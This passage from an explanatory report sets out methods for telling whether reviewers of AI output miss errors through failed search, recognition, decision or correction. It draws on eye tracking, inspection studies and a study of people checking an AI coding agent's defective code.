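| Unchecked quantity | 66 | 14 | 7 | 45 |

Almost half of those who had missed the SQL injection found it once they knew there was something to find, but only 7 of the 52 who had missed the unchecked quantity did. The other 45 were not necessarily decision failures, because a warned reviewer still has to search again, and some may have failed at search twice. In eight of their explanations, they said they had mistaken another bug in the code for the vulnerability. If the researchers had pointed to the line and asked for a verdict before revealing the answer, they could have identified who was unable to recognise the flaw.

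A recovery doesn't always mean that the search failed, either. Three participants said they had noticed the SQL injection the first time but weren't confident it was a problem, so they reported it only on the second look, after the warning settled their doubt. Those were decision failures, but a cued test would have counted them as search failures. A tester can reduce this mistake by asking reviewers, at the end of the ordinary review, to list anything they wondered about but didn't report.

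The extra time of a second look doesn't seem to explain the recoveries. Braz and colleagues had also planted an ordinary functional bug in the code, and none of the 70 participants who missed it in the first review reported it in the second. This evidence is only suggestive, because the warning had directed everyone's attention to security. The experiment also had no version of the code without a vulnerability, so it can't show how many people would have reported one that wasn't there.

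The most common explanation for finding the SQL injection late, with 13 mentions, was that the reviewer had needed a reminder to think about security. One participant had been looking mainly for good programming practice. These reviewers had the necessary knowledge and may well have read the vulnerable line, but they had not considered whether it was secure.

### Knowledge that readers fail to use

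People who revise a text leave many errors in it, either because they don't know how to correct them (a knowledge deficit) or because they know how but fail to apply that knowledge as they read (a processing deficit). In *Error-Correction in Text*, Plumb and colleagues (1994) planted errors in two texts and compared the number and types of errors that high school and college participants corrected under three conditions. Both groups left errors uncorrected mainly because they didn't detect them. The researchers suggest that people may lack strategies for finding errors, lack motivation, or misunderstand what the task requires.

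*Text Revision* (Hacker and colleagues, 1994) used a design close to a cued test. In one session, participants tried to detect errors of spelling, grammar and meaning in a text, and in another they tried to correct the same errors in workbook-style exercises. The researchers could then sort each error by whether the participant had detected it and whether they could correct it.

People seldom detected errors of grammar or meaning that they could not correct, and they also missed some that they could. For spelling, by contrast, knowing the right spelling may have been enough to notice a wrong one. How well a reviewer catches typing mistakes is therefore a poor guide to how well they catch false statements.

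A second experiment changed how people read. Some participants answered questions about the meaning of the text, others answered questions about its surface features, and a third group answered no questions. Both groups that answered questions detected nearly twice as many errors of meaning as the third group, but no more spelling or grammar errors. No one had taught them anything about the errors, so it seems that the questions led them to use knowledge they already had. Surprisingly, surface questions worked as well as questions about meaning, perhaps because any question makes people read more closely.

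These experiments suggest that reviewers can recover many misses in text once something directs their attention, but the experiments probably overstate how many. A correction exercise reveals that something is wrong, and the tasks required only ordinary language skills. Reviewers of an AI-written legal or medical summary are more likely to lack the knowledge needed to recognize an error.

The cued test can count an error as a search failure even when the reviewer read the line containing it. Many people who know the story of Noah will answer a question about how many animals Moses took onto the ark, because they read "Moses" and accept it without thinking. A reviewer may do the same with a wrong dose, then recognise the error on the retest. Without gaze or activity records, the tester can't tell whether the reviewer missed the error this way or never read the line. Teaching the reviewer more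 about doses wouldn't help in either case.

### Testing search and judgment as separate tasks

A tester can give reviewers two simpler tasks instead of going back over the misses, an approach called *part-task testing*. The flat-glass study in *Inspection of Sheet Materials* was an early example.

For the search task, the tester describes the kind of error and asks only where it is. For example, the tester might tell a reviewer that one dose in a clinical note differs from the pharmacy list and ask which one. The share of errors found is S. For the judgment task, the tester shows single statements beside the evidence, some wrong and some sound, and asks whether each is wrong. The share of wrong statements judged wrong is D, and the share of sound statements judged wrong is the false alarm rate. The tester then multiplies S by D and compares the result with the catch rate from a full review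 of similar documents. If the two differ, at least one of the tasks is too unlike the real work.

This takes more material than a cued test, since each task needs its own errors of matched difficulty. A shorter version measures one stage on its own and the whole task, then calculates the other stage by division. Rebsamen, Boucheix and Fayol (2010), in *Quality control in the optical industry*, collected this kind of data at a factory that makes lenses for glasses. Nine supervisors with more than 15 years of experience and nine inspectors with less than a year all examined the same 50 lenses twice at a replica of their workstation. In the first test, they said only whether each lens had a defect. A week later, they did a full inspection and judged whether each lens was acceptable, which depended on the defect's size and distance from the centre.

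Inspectors should have rejected twenty of the lenses, ten with borderline defects and ten with clear ones. The last column below is the share of these lenses that inspectors rejected divided by the share in which they detected a defect.

| Defect | Inspectors | Missed in the detection test | Accepted in full inspection | Implied D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline | Experts | 16% | 43% | 0.67 |
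| Borderline | Newer | 6% | 31% | 0.73 |
| Clear | Experts | 6% | 21% | 0.84 |
| Clear | Newer | 3% | 8% | 0.95 |

Across both groups, inspectors accepted 37% of the borderline lenses but had missed only 11% of the defects in the detection test. Most of the wrong acceptances were therefore decision failures. Training these inspectors to scan the lens more thoroughly would have prevented few of these errors.

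Surprisingly, the experts accepted more bad lenses than the newer inspectors. They also rejected fewer good ones. From the published error rates, the standard formulas give a sensitivity of about 2.2 for both groups, and a criterion of 0.62 for the experts against 0.26 for the newer inspectors. The two groups could tell good lenses from bad about equally well, but the experts wanted more evidence before rejecting one. (Rebsamen and colleagues calculated sensitivity in another way and credited the experts with more of it.)

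The study also shows how a search task can mislead. Ten lenses had small defects that the factory allowed. When asked to report every defect, the experts overlooked 48% of these and the newer inspectors overlooked 30%. The experts had probably learned to disregard harmless flaws, which saves time at work but lowers their test scores. An experienced clinician who has to list every discrepancy in a note may score lower for the same reason, so part-task tests should use errors that matter.

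People also report more defects when reporting is the whole task. Inspectors claimed to see a defect in 14% of the flawless lenses during the detection test, but rejected only 3% of them in the full inspection. They took almost ten seconds per lens on average in the full inspection, where no production target applied. The factory's standard was five seconds, so their search was probably worse on the factory floor than in the test.

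Inspection times also give some evidence about the search and decision stages. Full inspection took an average of 3.76 seconds longer than detection, which Rebsamen and colleagues took to be the decision time. The difference was only 0.4 seconds for flawless lenses, which have no flaws to judge, but 6.3 seconds for borderline bad ones. On the borderline lenses, newer inspectors needed 8.6 extra seconds and experts 4.1. The pattern fits a separate decision stage, but the subtraction assumes that people search the same way whether or not they will have to judge what they find.

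### Catch rates over time

Response times can also separate the stages without a second task. Koller, Drury and Schwaninger, in *Change of search time and non-search time in X-ray baggage screening*, give an equation that Spitz and Drury tested on sheet materials in 1978. In simpler notation,

P(t) = D × (1 − exp(−(t − t₀)/τ))

P(t) is the chance that the reviewer has caught the error by time t. The *non-search time*, t₀, covers everything except searching, such as examining the suspicious item, deciding and pressing a key. The reviewer can't catch the error before t₀. The *mean search time*, τ (tau), is the average time it takes to find the error, and exp is the exponential function. The part in brackets is S at time t, so the equation is still S × D, but S now depends on time. The exponential form assumes random search, in which a reviewer who hasn't yet found the error is equally likely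 to find it in each further second.

Take a reviewer with D = 0.80, t₀ = 3 seconds and τ = 12 seconds, checking short AI-drafted messages. After 14 seconds,

P(14) = 0.80 × (1 − exp(−11/12)) = 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48

and after 39 seconds,

P(39) = 0.80 × (1 − exp(−36/12)) = 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76

However long this reviewer searches, the curve never rises above 0.80. Compare someone who searches quickly but judges poorly, with τ = 3.4 seconds and D = 0.50:

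| Time per message | Slow search, better judgment | Quick search, poor judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 12% | 22% |
| 14 seconds | 48% | 48% |
| 39 seconds | 76% | 50% |

A test that stopped at 14 seconds would find no difference between the slow searcher and the poor judge. More time helps the slow searcher much more, because the poor judge has already found nearly all the errors and accepted half of them. The rising part of the curve therefore reflects search, and the plateau reflects decision. Ghylin and colleagues explain this in terms of resources and data: more effort improves search, but it can't improve a verdict when the judge lacks the information to reach the right one.

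To fit the curve, the tester sorts a reviewer's catches from fastest to slowest and works out what share of all the errors the reviewer had caught by each time. A rearrangement turns the curve into a straight line:

ln(1 − P(t)/D) = −(t − t₀)/τ

For the slow searcher, the left side is −0.92 at 14 seconds and −3.00 at 39 seconds. It falls by 2.08 in 25 seconds, or one twelfth per second, which recovers the τ of 12. The line crosses zero at three seconds, which is t₀. Koller and colleagues fitted such lines to airport screeners' response times and obtained an average r² of 0.96 for hits, where 1 is a perfect fit. Sorted times always produce a smoothly rising curve, which makes this r² less impressive. The researchers excluded anyone with fewer than five responses of the relevant kind, which is a low bar.

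The plateau is a bigger problem than the fit. Koller and colleagues set it equal to each screener's overall hit rate, which is reasonable if people search until more time would bring nothing new. But suppose the slow searcher habitually gives up after 14 seconds. The overall hit rate is then 0.48, and a tester who enters 0.48 for D will attribute all 52 misses per 100 errors to bad judgment, when 40 of them are search failures. The tester can avoid this by imposing time limits, for instance 5, 15, 40 and 80 seconds for different batches of messages. If people catch no more errors in 80 seconds than in 40, their hit rate has reached its plateau.

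Even when the curve really does plateau, some of the remaining misses can be search failures. If a reviewer never thinks of opening the patient's record, spending another hour on the message won't help them find an error that they could only detect by checking the record. The tester may then wrongly attribute the miss to the reviewer's judgment. A tester can avoid this by using only errors that reviewers can detect from the material on the screen.

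Ghylin, Drury and colleagues, in *Temporal Effects in a Security Inspection Task*, used the curve to diagnose why screeners' performance changed over time. They analysed data from 66 airport screeners who examined X-ray images for four hours or 1,000 images, whichever came first. Over time, the screeners detected fewer threats and raised fewer false alarms, while their ability to tell images with threats from images without them stayed about the same. Under signal detection theory alone, this pattern would indicate a stricter criterion. The fitted times suggested that shorter searches also played a part. For correctly detected threats, search time fell after the first hour, but non-search time did not change significantly. Screeners who search for less time find fewer threats and fewer harmless objects that look like threats, so detections and false alarms both fall. The researchers concluded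 that the criterion had shifted and that search had become shorter, but their data do not show how much each contributed.

### Why the curve does not suit long documents

Bags and short messages are separate items, each with its own start and finish, but people read a long report or an agent's log roughly in order. The time a reviewer takes to catch an error on page nine therefore depends mainly on how long the first eight pages took. Catch times then reflect where the tester put the errors, and the exponential curve has no meaning.

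Long reviews also break the other assumptions. Reviewers open files, wait for tests to run and answer the phone, so t₀ varies from one error to the next. Finding one error may change how they search for others. Few people review enough long documents to catch the dozens of errors that a fit requires. Splitting the document into timed fragments would solve some of these problems, but it would also remove the contradictions between distant passages that make long documents hard to check.

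A cruder method that still works is to give a random half of the reviewers twice as much time and compare the two groups' catch rates. In the example above, going from 14 to 28 seconds would raise the slow searcher's rate from 48% to 70%, and the poor judge's from 48% to 50%. A large gain shows that hurried search was causing many of the misses. A small gain is ambiguous, since reviewers may have judged badly, left the extra time unused or never opened the right source.

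### Choosing a procedure

| Procedure | Extra work | Best suited to | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cued test | A short retest with decoys | Documents, code and logs of any length | Pointing makes reviewers suspicious |
| Part-task testing | Two sets of matched errors, plus a full review | Recurring errors with a clear standard | People behave differently in the simple tasks |
| Time curve | Many short items with imposed time limits | Single messages, claims or images | Early stopping looks like poor judgment |

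The cued test suits most teams that review AI output because it uses documents they already have, and its decoys give some warning when the result is unreliable. Part-task testing is worth the extra effort before an expensive decision, such as training a whole department, because it can contradict the diagnosis as well as supply one. The time curve is most useful for deciding how many seconds to allow for each item.

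## Using gaze and activity records

A reviewer who recognises an error in a cued test may have skipped the line containing it during the ordinary review, or read the line without reporting the error. A record of the ordinary review can sometimes show which happened. The most detailed records come from eye trackers, which radiology researchers have used to classify misses since the 1970s. Review software can also log which files a person opened and which tests they ran, at almost no cost.

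### Three classes of miss

When people look at an image or a page, their eyes hold still for a fraction of a second (a *fixation*), then jump to another point (a *saccade*). An eye tracker, typically an infrared camera near the screen, records where each fixation falls and how long it lasts. *Dwell time* is the total time the eyes rest on a region.

In 1978, Kundel, Nodine and Carmody recorded radiologists' eye movements as they searched chest X-rays for lung nodules, small round spots that may be early cancers. They classified each missed nodule by how close the radiologist's gaze came to it and how long it stayed there. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* gives their cut-offs as 2.8 degrees of visual angle, about 3 cm on a screen 60 cm away, and 600 milliseconds. If the gaze never came that close to the nodule, the miss was a search failure.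 If it came that close but stayed for less than 600 milliseconds, the miss was a recognition failure, because the radiologist had apparently not picked the nodule out from its background. If it stayed longer, the miss was a decision failure, on the assumption that the radiologist had noticed something there and wrongly dismissed it.

Of the misses, 30% were search failures, 25% were recognition failures and 45% were decision failures. Reviews still repeat these percentages, but *New approaches to the analysis of eye movement behaviour across expertise* (Crowe, Gilchrist and Kent, 2018) reports that they come from only 20 misses by four radiologists. The counts are therefore six, five and nine. Even if the 20 misses were independent, the 95% interval for the decision share would run from 23% to 67%.

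Whether these radiologists failed mainly at search or at decision also depends on how recognition failures, the middle class, are classified. If they count as failures to notice, 55% of the misses were search failures. Donovan and Litchfield (2013), in *Looking for cancer*, stress instead that radiologists had looked at 70% of the nodules they missed.

The choice also changes S and D. The reviewer from the earlier examples finds 60 of 100 errors and judges 48 of them correctly. If the reviewer's eyes passed briefly over 14 of the 40 unnoticed errors, a tester who counts every glance as a find gets S = 0.74 and D = 0.65, instead of 0.60 and 0.80. The product is 0.48 either way, but the reviewer now seems to need much more help with judgment. It makes more sense to count recognition failures as search failures, because a person who never registered an error cannot have judged it.

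### Chest films and CT scans

Later work on chest films also found that radiologists look at most of the nodules they miss. Manning, Ethell and Donovan, in *Detection or decision errors?* (2004), tracked the eyes of four radiologists on 45 chest images. The radiologists looked at every nodule they missed, for 3.1 seconds on average and for over a second in 65% of cases. By the usual rule, none of these misses was a search failure and about two-thirds were decision failures. The radiologists spent twice as long on the nodules they reported. When they correctly judged a spot normal, they did so in under a second 80% of the time.

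The proportions of search, recognition and decision failures vary by task. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (Wu and Wolfe, 2019) reviews experiments on images with several abnormalities, where finding one makes people more likely to miss another. On chest films, Berbaum and colleagues attributed 58% of these misses to decision, 35% to recognition and very few to search. In some abdominal examinations, however, most were search failures.

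Computed tomography (CT) replaces the single film with a stack of images, each showing a thin slice of the body, and the radiologist scrolls through them. Structures no longer overlap, so an abnormality is easier to judge, but the radiologist has far more to look through. Wu and Wolfe suspect that CT turns decision failures into search failures, but they say nobody has done the right studies to settle it. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* cites one lung CT study with relatively few decision failures. It also cites a study of simulated flights through the colon in which most misses were recognition failures and almost none were search failures.

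The mix of failures varies even between people who do the same task. Some radiologists, called scanners, look widely over each slice before moving to the next. Others, called drillers, keep their eyes on one area while scrolling quickly through the slices. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance* puts search failures at 60% for scanners and 30% for drillers. A team that reviews both short AI-drafted messages and long agent logs should therefore expect the mix to differ between the two, and possibly between reviewers.

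*Characterizing search, recognition, and decision in the detection of lung nodules*, a 2015 paper by Rubin and colleagues, measured the variation between readers on a larger scale. Thirteen radiologists read 40 lung scans containing 157 artificial nodules, each 5 mm across and placed at random. The researchers counted a part of the lung as searched if it lay within 50 pixels (about 3 cm) of any point where the radiologist looked. On average, the radiologists spent 3 minutes 16 seconds on a scan and searched only 26.7% of the lung.

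For one radiologist, this searched region contained 100 of the 157 nodules. They reported 47 of those, which gives an S of 0.64 and a D of 0.47. For another, the region contained 124 nodules, of which they reported 103, giving an S of 0.79 and a D of 0.83. D here covers both recognition and decision because the experiment did not separate them. The first radiologist would have caught about 74 nodules by looking near all 157 and reporting the same share, or 100 by reporting every nodule they did look near. Someone who knew only that most of the lung went unsearched would probably have told this radiologist to look at more of it, even though that would have helped less than reporting every nodule they looked near.

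### From looking to seeing

These classifications depend on two unreliable assumptions: that people see what lies near their gaze, and that a long look means they noticed something.

Nobody knows exactly how far useful vision extends around the point of gaze. Wu and Wolfe cite one study in which a radius of 3.5 degrees was most effective for finding faint lung nodules. In another, where images appeared for only 300 milliseconds, the detection rate halved when the nodule was 5 degrees away. The distance also depends on the target's size and the clutter around it. Because area grows with the square of the radius, widening the assumed circle from 2.8 to 3.5 degrees increases its area by 56%, so some search failures become recognition failures even though the radiologist did nothing different. Wu and Wolfe therefore put more trust in comparisons of how much of an image people examined under different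 conditions than in any absolute figure.

In Rubin and colleagues' experiment, 990 of the 992 correct detections lay within 50 pixels of a gaze point, which suggests that the circle was wide enough. It does not show that the radiologists could see everything inside the circle, since a circle covering the whole lung would pass the same test. The radiologists also examined some of the lung outside the circle. Although the nodules were placed at random, the quarter of the lung that counted as searched contained between 55% and 91% of them, depending on the radiologist. Wu and Wolfe treat this as an example of experts learning where they need not look, but knowing the likely places does not help anyone find nodules at random positions. The radiologists more probably glimpsed many of the nodules from further away and then moved their eyes towards them.

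The time cut-off is just as uncertain. The original was 600 milliseconds, but *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* gives about half a second, Manning and colleagues used about one second, and Donovan and Litchfield borrowed 1,000 milliseconds from research on mammograms. An 800-millisecond look is therefore a decision failure under some of these rules and a recognition failure under others. Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021), in *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*, warn that any single cut-off may misclassify misses, because some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others.

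How long people look at a target also varies with their expertise. Donovan and Litchfield had 40 observers search chest X-rays: ten radiology experts, 20 radiography students and ten people with no medical training. The experts and the untrained observers both spent less time on the nodules than the students did, but the experts were far better at identifying them. An expert may complete a judgment in a short look, while a beginner who looks just as briefly may not have registered anything. A tester who used one cut-off for everybody would record an expert's quick mistake as a recognition failure.

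#### The gorilla

In 2013, Drew and colleagues put an image of a gorilla into five slices of the last CT scan that 24 radiologists searched for nodules. Twenty of them did not notice it, even though people detected it easily in control conditions. According to Wu and Wolfe, the radiologists spent an average of nearly six seconds on the five slices, and their eyes rested on the gorilla for an average of 329 milliseconds. That average may include a few who never looked at it, but Wu and Wolfe regard most of the misses as recognition failures. A radiologist who considered the gorilla would be unlikely to decide that it was normal lung tissue.

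Radiologists have no reason to look for a gorilla in a lung. But *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a review of such failures of awareness, found five papers on radiology. Some of them tested real findings that the radiologists were not looking for, such as a large breast mass. The programmers who missed the SQL injection because they were reviewing for good programming practice may have failed in the same way.

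Even reviewers who know what to look for can look at an error and miss it. Adamo and colleagues describe an "attentional blink", in which people miss a target if they look at it roughly 200 to 500 milliseconds after finding another. A reviewer who has just spotted a wrong date may look straight at the wrong dose beside it without noticing the error.

#### Pupils and tiny eye movements

Two recent studies looked for signs, other than viewing time, of what happens when the eyes rest on an abnormality. *Non-Conscious Detection of "Missed" Lung Nodules by Radiologists* (DiGirolamo, Sorcini and colleagues, 2025) compared places where radiologists missed a nodule with similar places in normal tissue. According to *Using Eye Tracking to Understand Non-Conscious Detection of Small Lung Nodules*, a summary by the eye tracker's manufacturer, SR Research, six radiologists read 18 CT scans and missed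 59% of the 16 nodules on average. Their eyes stayed on the missed nodules for 228 milliseconds, compared with 175 milliseconds on normal tissue, and their pupils were about 7% larger. Six people without medical training showed no significant difference in either measure.

DiGirolamo and colleagues conclude that the radiologists detected these nodules unconsciously. If so, a brief look can involve more processing than the term "recognition failure" implies. But a radiologist who consciously noticed a faint spot and dismissed it at once might produce the same measurements, and that would be a decision failure. The pupil result is also fragile. Among the untrained people, the difference in pupil size was about three times as large as the radiologists' and in the opposite direction, yet it was not statistically significant, so measurements from groups of six evidently vary a lot.

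In *Microsaccade Dynamics Enhance Nodule Detection and Discriminate Reader Expertise Levels*, Alexander, Waite and colleagues (2026) studied microsaccades, involuntary eye movements of less than one degree made while a person is looking at one spot. They had 26 people, from untrained observers to senior radiologists, search 148 chest X-rays that each contained one nodule. People made more microsaccades while looking at the nodule than while looking elsewhere, but only when they located it correctly. The researchers argue that viewing time alone is not enough for detection, and that microsaccades help the eye gather information.

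Their best control supports this only in part. To rule out the effect of longer viewing, they matched fixations on the nodule with equally long fixations elsewhere, and still found more microsaccades on the nodule. But they could do this only for correct answers, because people who missed a nodule had seldom looked at it for long. The experiment therefore does not compare equally long looks at found and missed nodules. Noticing a nodule might also cause the extra movements.

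Neither measure can yet be used to classify an individual miss, but both suggest that two looks of the same length can differ in what the person took in. Both are also impractical in an ordinary office. Alexander and colleagues used a chin rest and a tracker that took 500 measurements a second, and counted movements as short as six milliseconds. Many office trackers take 60 measurements a second, or one every 17 milliseconds, and would miss such movements.

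#### What long looks can still reveal

*The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance* reports that radiologists' performance improved by 16% when they reread images with feedback on where they had looked longest. A second look can therefore correct some of the misses that the time rule classifies as decision failures. However, Wu and Wolfe note that gaze feedback has not helped in some other search tasks.

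Manning and colleagues suggest telling radiologists that the longer they deliberate before calling a spot normal, the more likely they are to be wrong. This would cause many false alarms if errors were rare. Suppose a reviewer accepts 1,000 passages, 20 of them wrong, and spends a long time on 65% of the wrong ones and 20% of the sound ones, as the radiologists did. The reviewer would then have spent a long time on 13 wrong passages and 196 sound ones. Only about 6% of these passages would be wrong, compared with 2% of all the accepted passages.

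Asking people where they looked can't replace eye tracking. Wu and Wolfe describe an experiment by Võ and colleagues in which people viewed a scene for three seconds, then clicked on 12 places where they thought they had looked. They were no more accurate about their own gaze than about where another person might have looked. A reviewer who says "I'm sure I checked that line" may be reporting what a sensible reviewer would have done.

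### Reading text and code

Gaze is harder to interpret in text than in an X-ray. Radiologists often look at a spot because it seems suspicious, but readers look at most lines because those lines come next. A long look at a sentence may mean that the reader doubts it, or only that it is badly written.

In *Don't blink*, Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021) compared how often physicians detected two kinds of out-of-place item in written radiology reports. One of four reports contained either a misplaced examination finding or a line from the television series *Doctor Who*. An eye tracker would identify the physicians who missed the item because they skipped the sentence. For the others who missed it, the tracker would show that their eyes had reached the words, but not that they had understood them, as with the question about Moses and the ark.

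The radiologists' 2.8-degree circle is also far too wide for text. At a distance of 60 cm, it extends about 3 cm above and below the point of gaze, which covers roughly a dozen lines of ordinary print. A person looking at one of those lines cannot read the others. A tester who used this circle would record a whole paragraph as examined when the reader had looked at only one sentence.

When an error is a mismatch between two places, the most useful evidence is gaze that moves between them. A reviewer who looks from the dose in the note to the dose on the packet and back has probably compared the two. If they look at the note for ten seconds but never at the packet, they did not compare the doses, even if they seemed to read thoroughly.

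Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, observed such comparisons in a study of 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations. Each participant reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines, with up to ten minutes for each file. In two of the files, one or two pieces of code carried a label attributing them to a fictional AI tool, along with the prompt supposedly used. People had written all the code. The same pieces appeared with the label for some participants and without it for others, so any difference in gaze came from the labelling, not from the quality of the code.

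Participants spent longer looking at labelled code. They spent an extra five seconds on a six-line piece that took about 15 seconds without a label, and an extra 15 seconds (60%) on a more complex 25-line piece. The difference was negligible for very short pieces. Their saccade length did not change. Khojah and colleagues treat short saccades as a sign of careful, line-by-line reading, so they conclude that participants spent more time on labelled code but did not review it more thoroughly. Many participants had said they did, which is another reason to distrust reviewers' accounts of their own attention.

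Besides stating who wrote the code, the label highlighted the code on the screen and supplied a prompt, and either of these could have held people's gaze. Fourteen participants said they used the prompt. Some treated it as a specification, looking back and forth between the prompt and the code to check one against the other. That could improve search, even with saccades of the same length, because it exposes code that works but does something nobody asked for.

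The researchers had also planted faults in the files, but they told participants they would not assess performance, and they did not score who found which fault. The study therefore does not show whether the extra time helped people catch more errors, or whether they missed faults through failures of search, recognition or decision. To classify the misses, the researchers would have needed to match each participant's comments with the planted faults and then examine how the participant had looked at each fault they missed. Khojah and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people who looked longer at faulty code found more bugs, but people may also look longer because they have already found something.

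### Files opened, pages scrolled and tests run

Most teams will not use eye trackers, though their software may already log what reviewers do. These logs are too coarse to show recognition failures, but they can show that a reviewer never had the evidence on the screen. The table applies when the reviewer missed a known error and the tester knows what would have revealed it.

| What the log shows | What it can prove | What remains uncertain |
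|---|---|---|
| The reviewer never opened the source | They did not see evidence available only there | Why they left it closed |
| The reviewer opened the source | They had access to the evidence | Whether they reached the relevant line |
| The reviewer never scrolled to the passage | They did not read it | Whether they would have recognised the error |
| The passage was on the screen | They could have read it | Whether they did |
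| The reviewer never ran the revealing test | They did not see its result | Whether they would have understood it |
| The reviewer ran the test and it failed | The evidence existed during the review | Whether they read the output |
| The reviewer edited the faulty sentence | They had the sentence in view | Whether they noticed the faulty part |

Scrolling times can show that a reviewer didn't read a passage carefully, even though it was on the screen. At a typical adult reading speed of 250 words a minute, a 500-word page takes two minutes, so a reviewer who had it on the screen for 20 seconds could have read about a sixth of it. But ten minutes on the screen is weak evidence of careful reading, because the reviewer may have been on the phone.

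The tester needs to read test logs with similar care, because a passing test is evidence only about the behaviour it exercises. A reviewer who ran 200 tests has still made a search failure if none of them used the input that breaks the program. The tester therefore has to check whether any of the tests could have exposed the defect, and the number of tests is little guide to this.

Gaze and activity records provide stronger evidence of search failures than of decision failures. To reject a false claim on the basis of a source, a reviewer must open the source, reach the relevant line, take it in and judge it correctly. If the log shows that the reviewer never opened the source, the miss is a search failure, because the later steps can't have happened. If the reviewer did open it, they may have failed at any of the remaining steps, and only a failure at the last step is a decision failure.

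Even the firmer inference depends on two conditions. The evidence must not have been available elsewhere, such as on paper, on a second screen or in an earlier conversation with the patient. The reviewer must also have been unable to recognise the error from the draft alone, since otherwise not opening the source doesn't explain why they accepted it. Even when both conditions hold, the reason the reviewer didn't open the source is still unknown. They may have forgotten, lacked the time, or found the claim so plausible that checking seemed unnecessary. All three are search failures, but a reminder might help with the first and do nothing for the third.

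Reviewers who know that a manager counts their clicks may start opening every source without reading it. The logs would then show fewer search failures even if reviewers caught no more errors. A tester should therefore compare the logs with the catch rate on seeded errors. If reviewers open more sources but don't catch more of these errors, the tester should doubt that they are searching better.

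A log works best together with a cued test. Suppose a reviewer misses 52 errors that only the patients' records could expose. The log shows that the reviewer never opened the record for 24 of them and opened it without displaying the relevant page for another nine. At least 33 of the misses are therefore search failures, and at most 19 are decision failures. The tester then puts the relevant line of the record beside each of those 19 statements, and the reviewer recognises 12 of the errors. Missing the other seven even with the line in view shows a gap in judgment, whether or not the reviewer read the line the first time. The 12 remain ambiguous, because the reviewer may have overlooked the line on an open page or may have read it and failed to flag the mismatch. Gaze records would help most with these 12. If the reviewer's eyes never reached the line, the miss was a search failure, but a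 long look at the line would not prove a decision failure.

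## Where reviewers of a coding agent's work failed

When programmers check code by running it, their test inputs show what evidence they had. Dissanayake and colleagues used records of these inputs to track how far each of 36 people got towards catching a hidden defect while reviewing an AI coding agent's work. Most misses happened at the search stage and a few at the decision stage. In a few other cases, the reviewer recognised the defect but failed to repair it.

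Each participant did six short Python tasks, such as totalling members' charges, and the agent wrote one function for each. In two tasks its code was correct. In two others the code failed the supplied checks, automatic tests that it had to pass before the participant could move on. In the remaining two the code contained a *silent defect*, an error that the checks do not expose. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent. They worked in two rounds, with one task of each kind per round, and saw how their first three solutions had performed before starting the second round.

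### Choosing a test that exposes the fault

In the billing task, the agent had to combine a member's approved charges, refunds and cancellations into a total. Its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. If a member pays $40 and gets $40 back, the total should be $0, but the faulty code gives $40. The code still gives the right total in a test with only approved charges, or in one that also has a cancelled charge, which should add nothing.

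Search therefore includes choosing what to test. A flaw in glass or a patient's record exists before the reviewer looks for it, but the reviewer of a program often has to create the evidence by imagining how the program might fail and then testing it. A reviewer who never tries a refund has made a search failure, however closely they read the output.

Course slides from George Mason University give four conditions for observing a fault. The test must reach the faulty code and put the program into an incorrect internal state, the error must carry through to the final result, and the tester must look at the part of the result that is wrong. In the billing task, a test without a refund never reaches the fault. In another task, the code had to merge overlapping class times in the same room. The agent wrote "less than or equal to" where the code needed "less than", so it also merged back-to-back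 classes. Ordinary tests with two classes in a room run that line, but the result is wrong only if one class starts exactly when the other ends.

The amount of code that a reviewer's tests run is therefore a poor measure of search. Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, had 32 professional programmers and 42 advanced students look for faults in small programs, by reading the code or by running tests. The testing software secretly recorded every input, so the researchers could work out which faults had become visible in the output. On average, the tests exposed 68% of the faults, and the testers noticed 70% of those. The professionals' tests ran 97% of the programs' statements on average, but this coverage had no correlation with how many faults they found. (Coverage was so close to 100% for most people that a correlation would have been hard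 to detect.)

People also tend to choose tests that a program is likely to pass. In two experiments, Teasley, Leventhal and colleagues (1994), in *Why Software Testing Is Sometimes Ineffective*, found that testers mostly tested what the specification said the software should do. Greater expertise and fuller specifications only partly reduced this tendency. *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (2017), a review of earlier research, reports that testers run more tests that confirm the expected behaviour than tests that could reveal a failure.

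### Seventy-one silent defects

One participant did nothing on their last silent-defect task, which left 71 cases. For each, Dissanayake and colleagues built a timeline from the participant's messages to the agent, test inputs, edits and other logged actions. Participants went beyond the supplied checks in 65 cases. In 40 they examined a risk related to the task's requirements, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that could reveal the defect. They recognised the defect in 30 cases and repaired it in 26. Two more repairs came about by other routes. (The paper's text credits reading the code for both, while a figure caption credits a generic check for one.)

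| What happened | Cases | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied checks alone | 6 | Search |
| Made only generic extra checks | 23 | Search |
| Tested a plausible but unrelated risk | 5 | Search |
| Produced revealing evidence and misread it | 5 | Decision |
| Recognised the defect but did not repair it | 4 | Correction |
| Repaired it after a relevant check | 26 | None |
| Repaired it by another route | 2 | None |

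The last column applies terms from inspection research that Dissanayake and colleagues do not use. On this reading, 34 of the 43 unresolved cases (79%) were search failures, five were decision failures and four were correction failures.

Generic checks were the largest group. Some participants reran the example from the task description, and others asked the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for. One said they had run the test cases and the supplied checks and, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct." Another participant noticed that the example did not cover a requirement to ignore capital letters, tested that requirement and saw the code fail.

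Such light checking is common outside the laboratory too. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) surveyed researchers who write code with AI. Of their accounts, 53% mentioned running the code, but only 3% mentioned automated tests. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, some of whom treat test results as a guarantee that an agent's code is correct.

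With correction as a third stage, the simple model becomes

chance of resolving a defect = S × D × C

where C is the chance that a reviewer who recognises a defect repairs it. Leaving aside the two unusual repairs, S is 35/71, or 0.49, D is 30/35, or 0.86, and C is 26/30, or 0.87. Their product is 0.37. If every participant had produced revealing evidence and the other two figures had stayed the same, they would have resolved 74% of the defects. Perfect judgment would have raised the rate only to 43%, and perfect repair to 42%.

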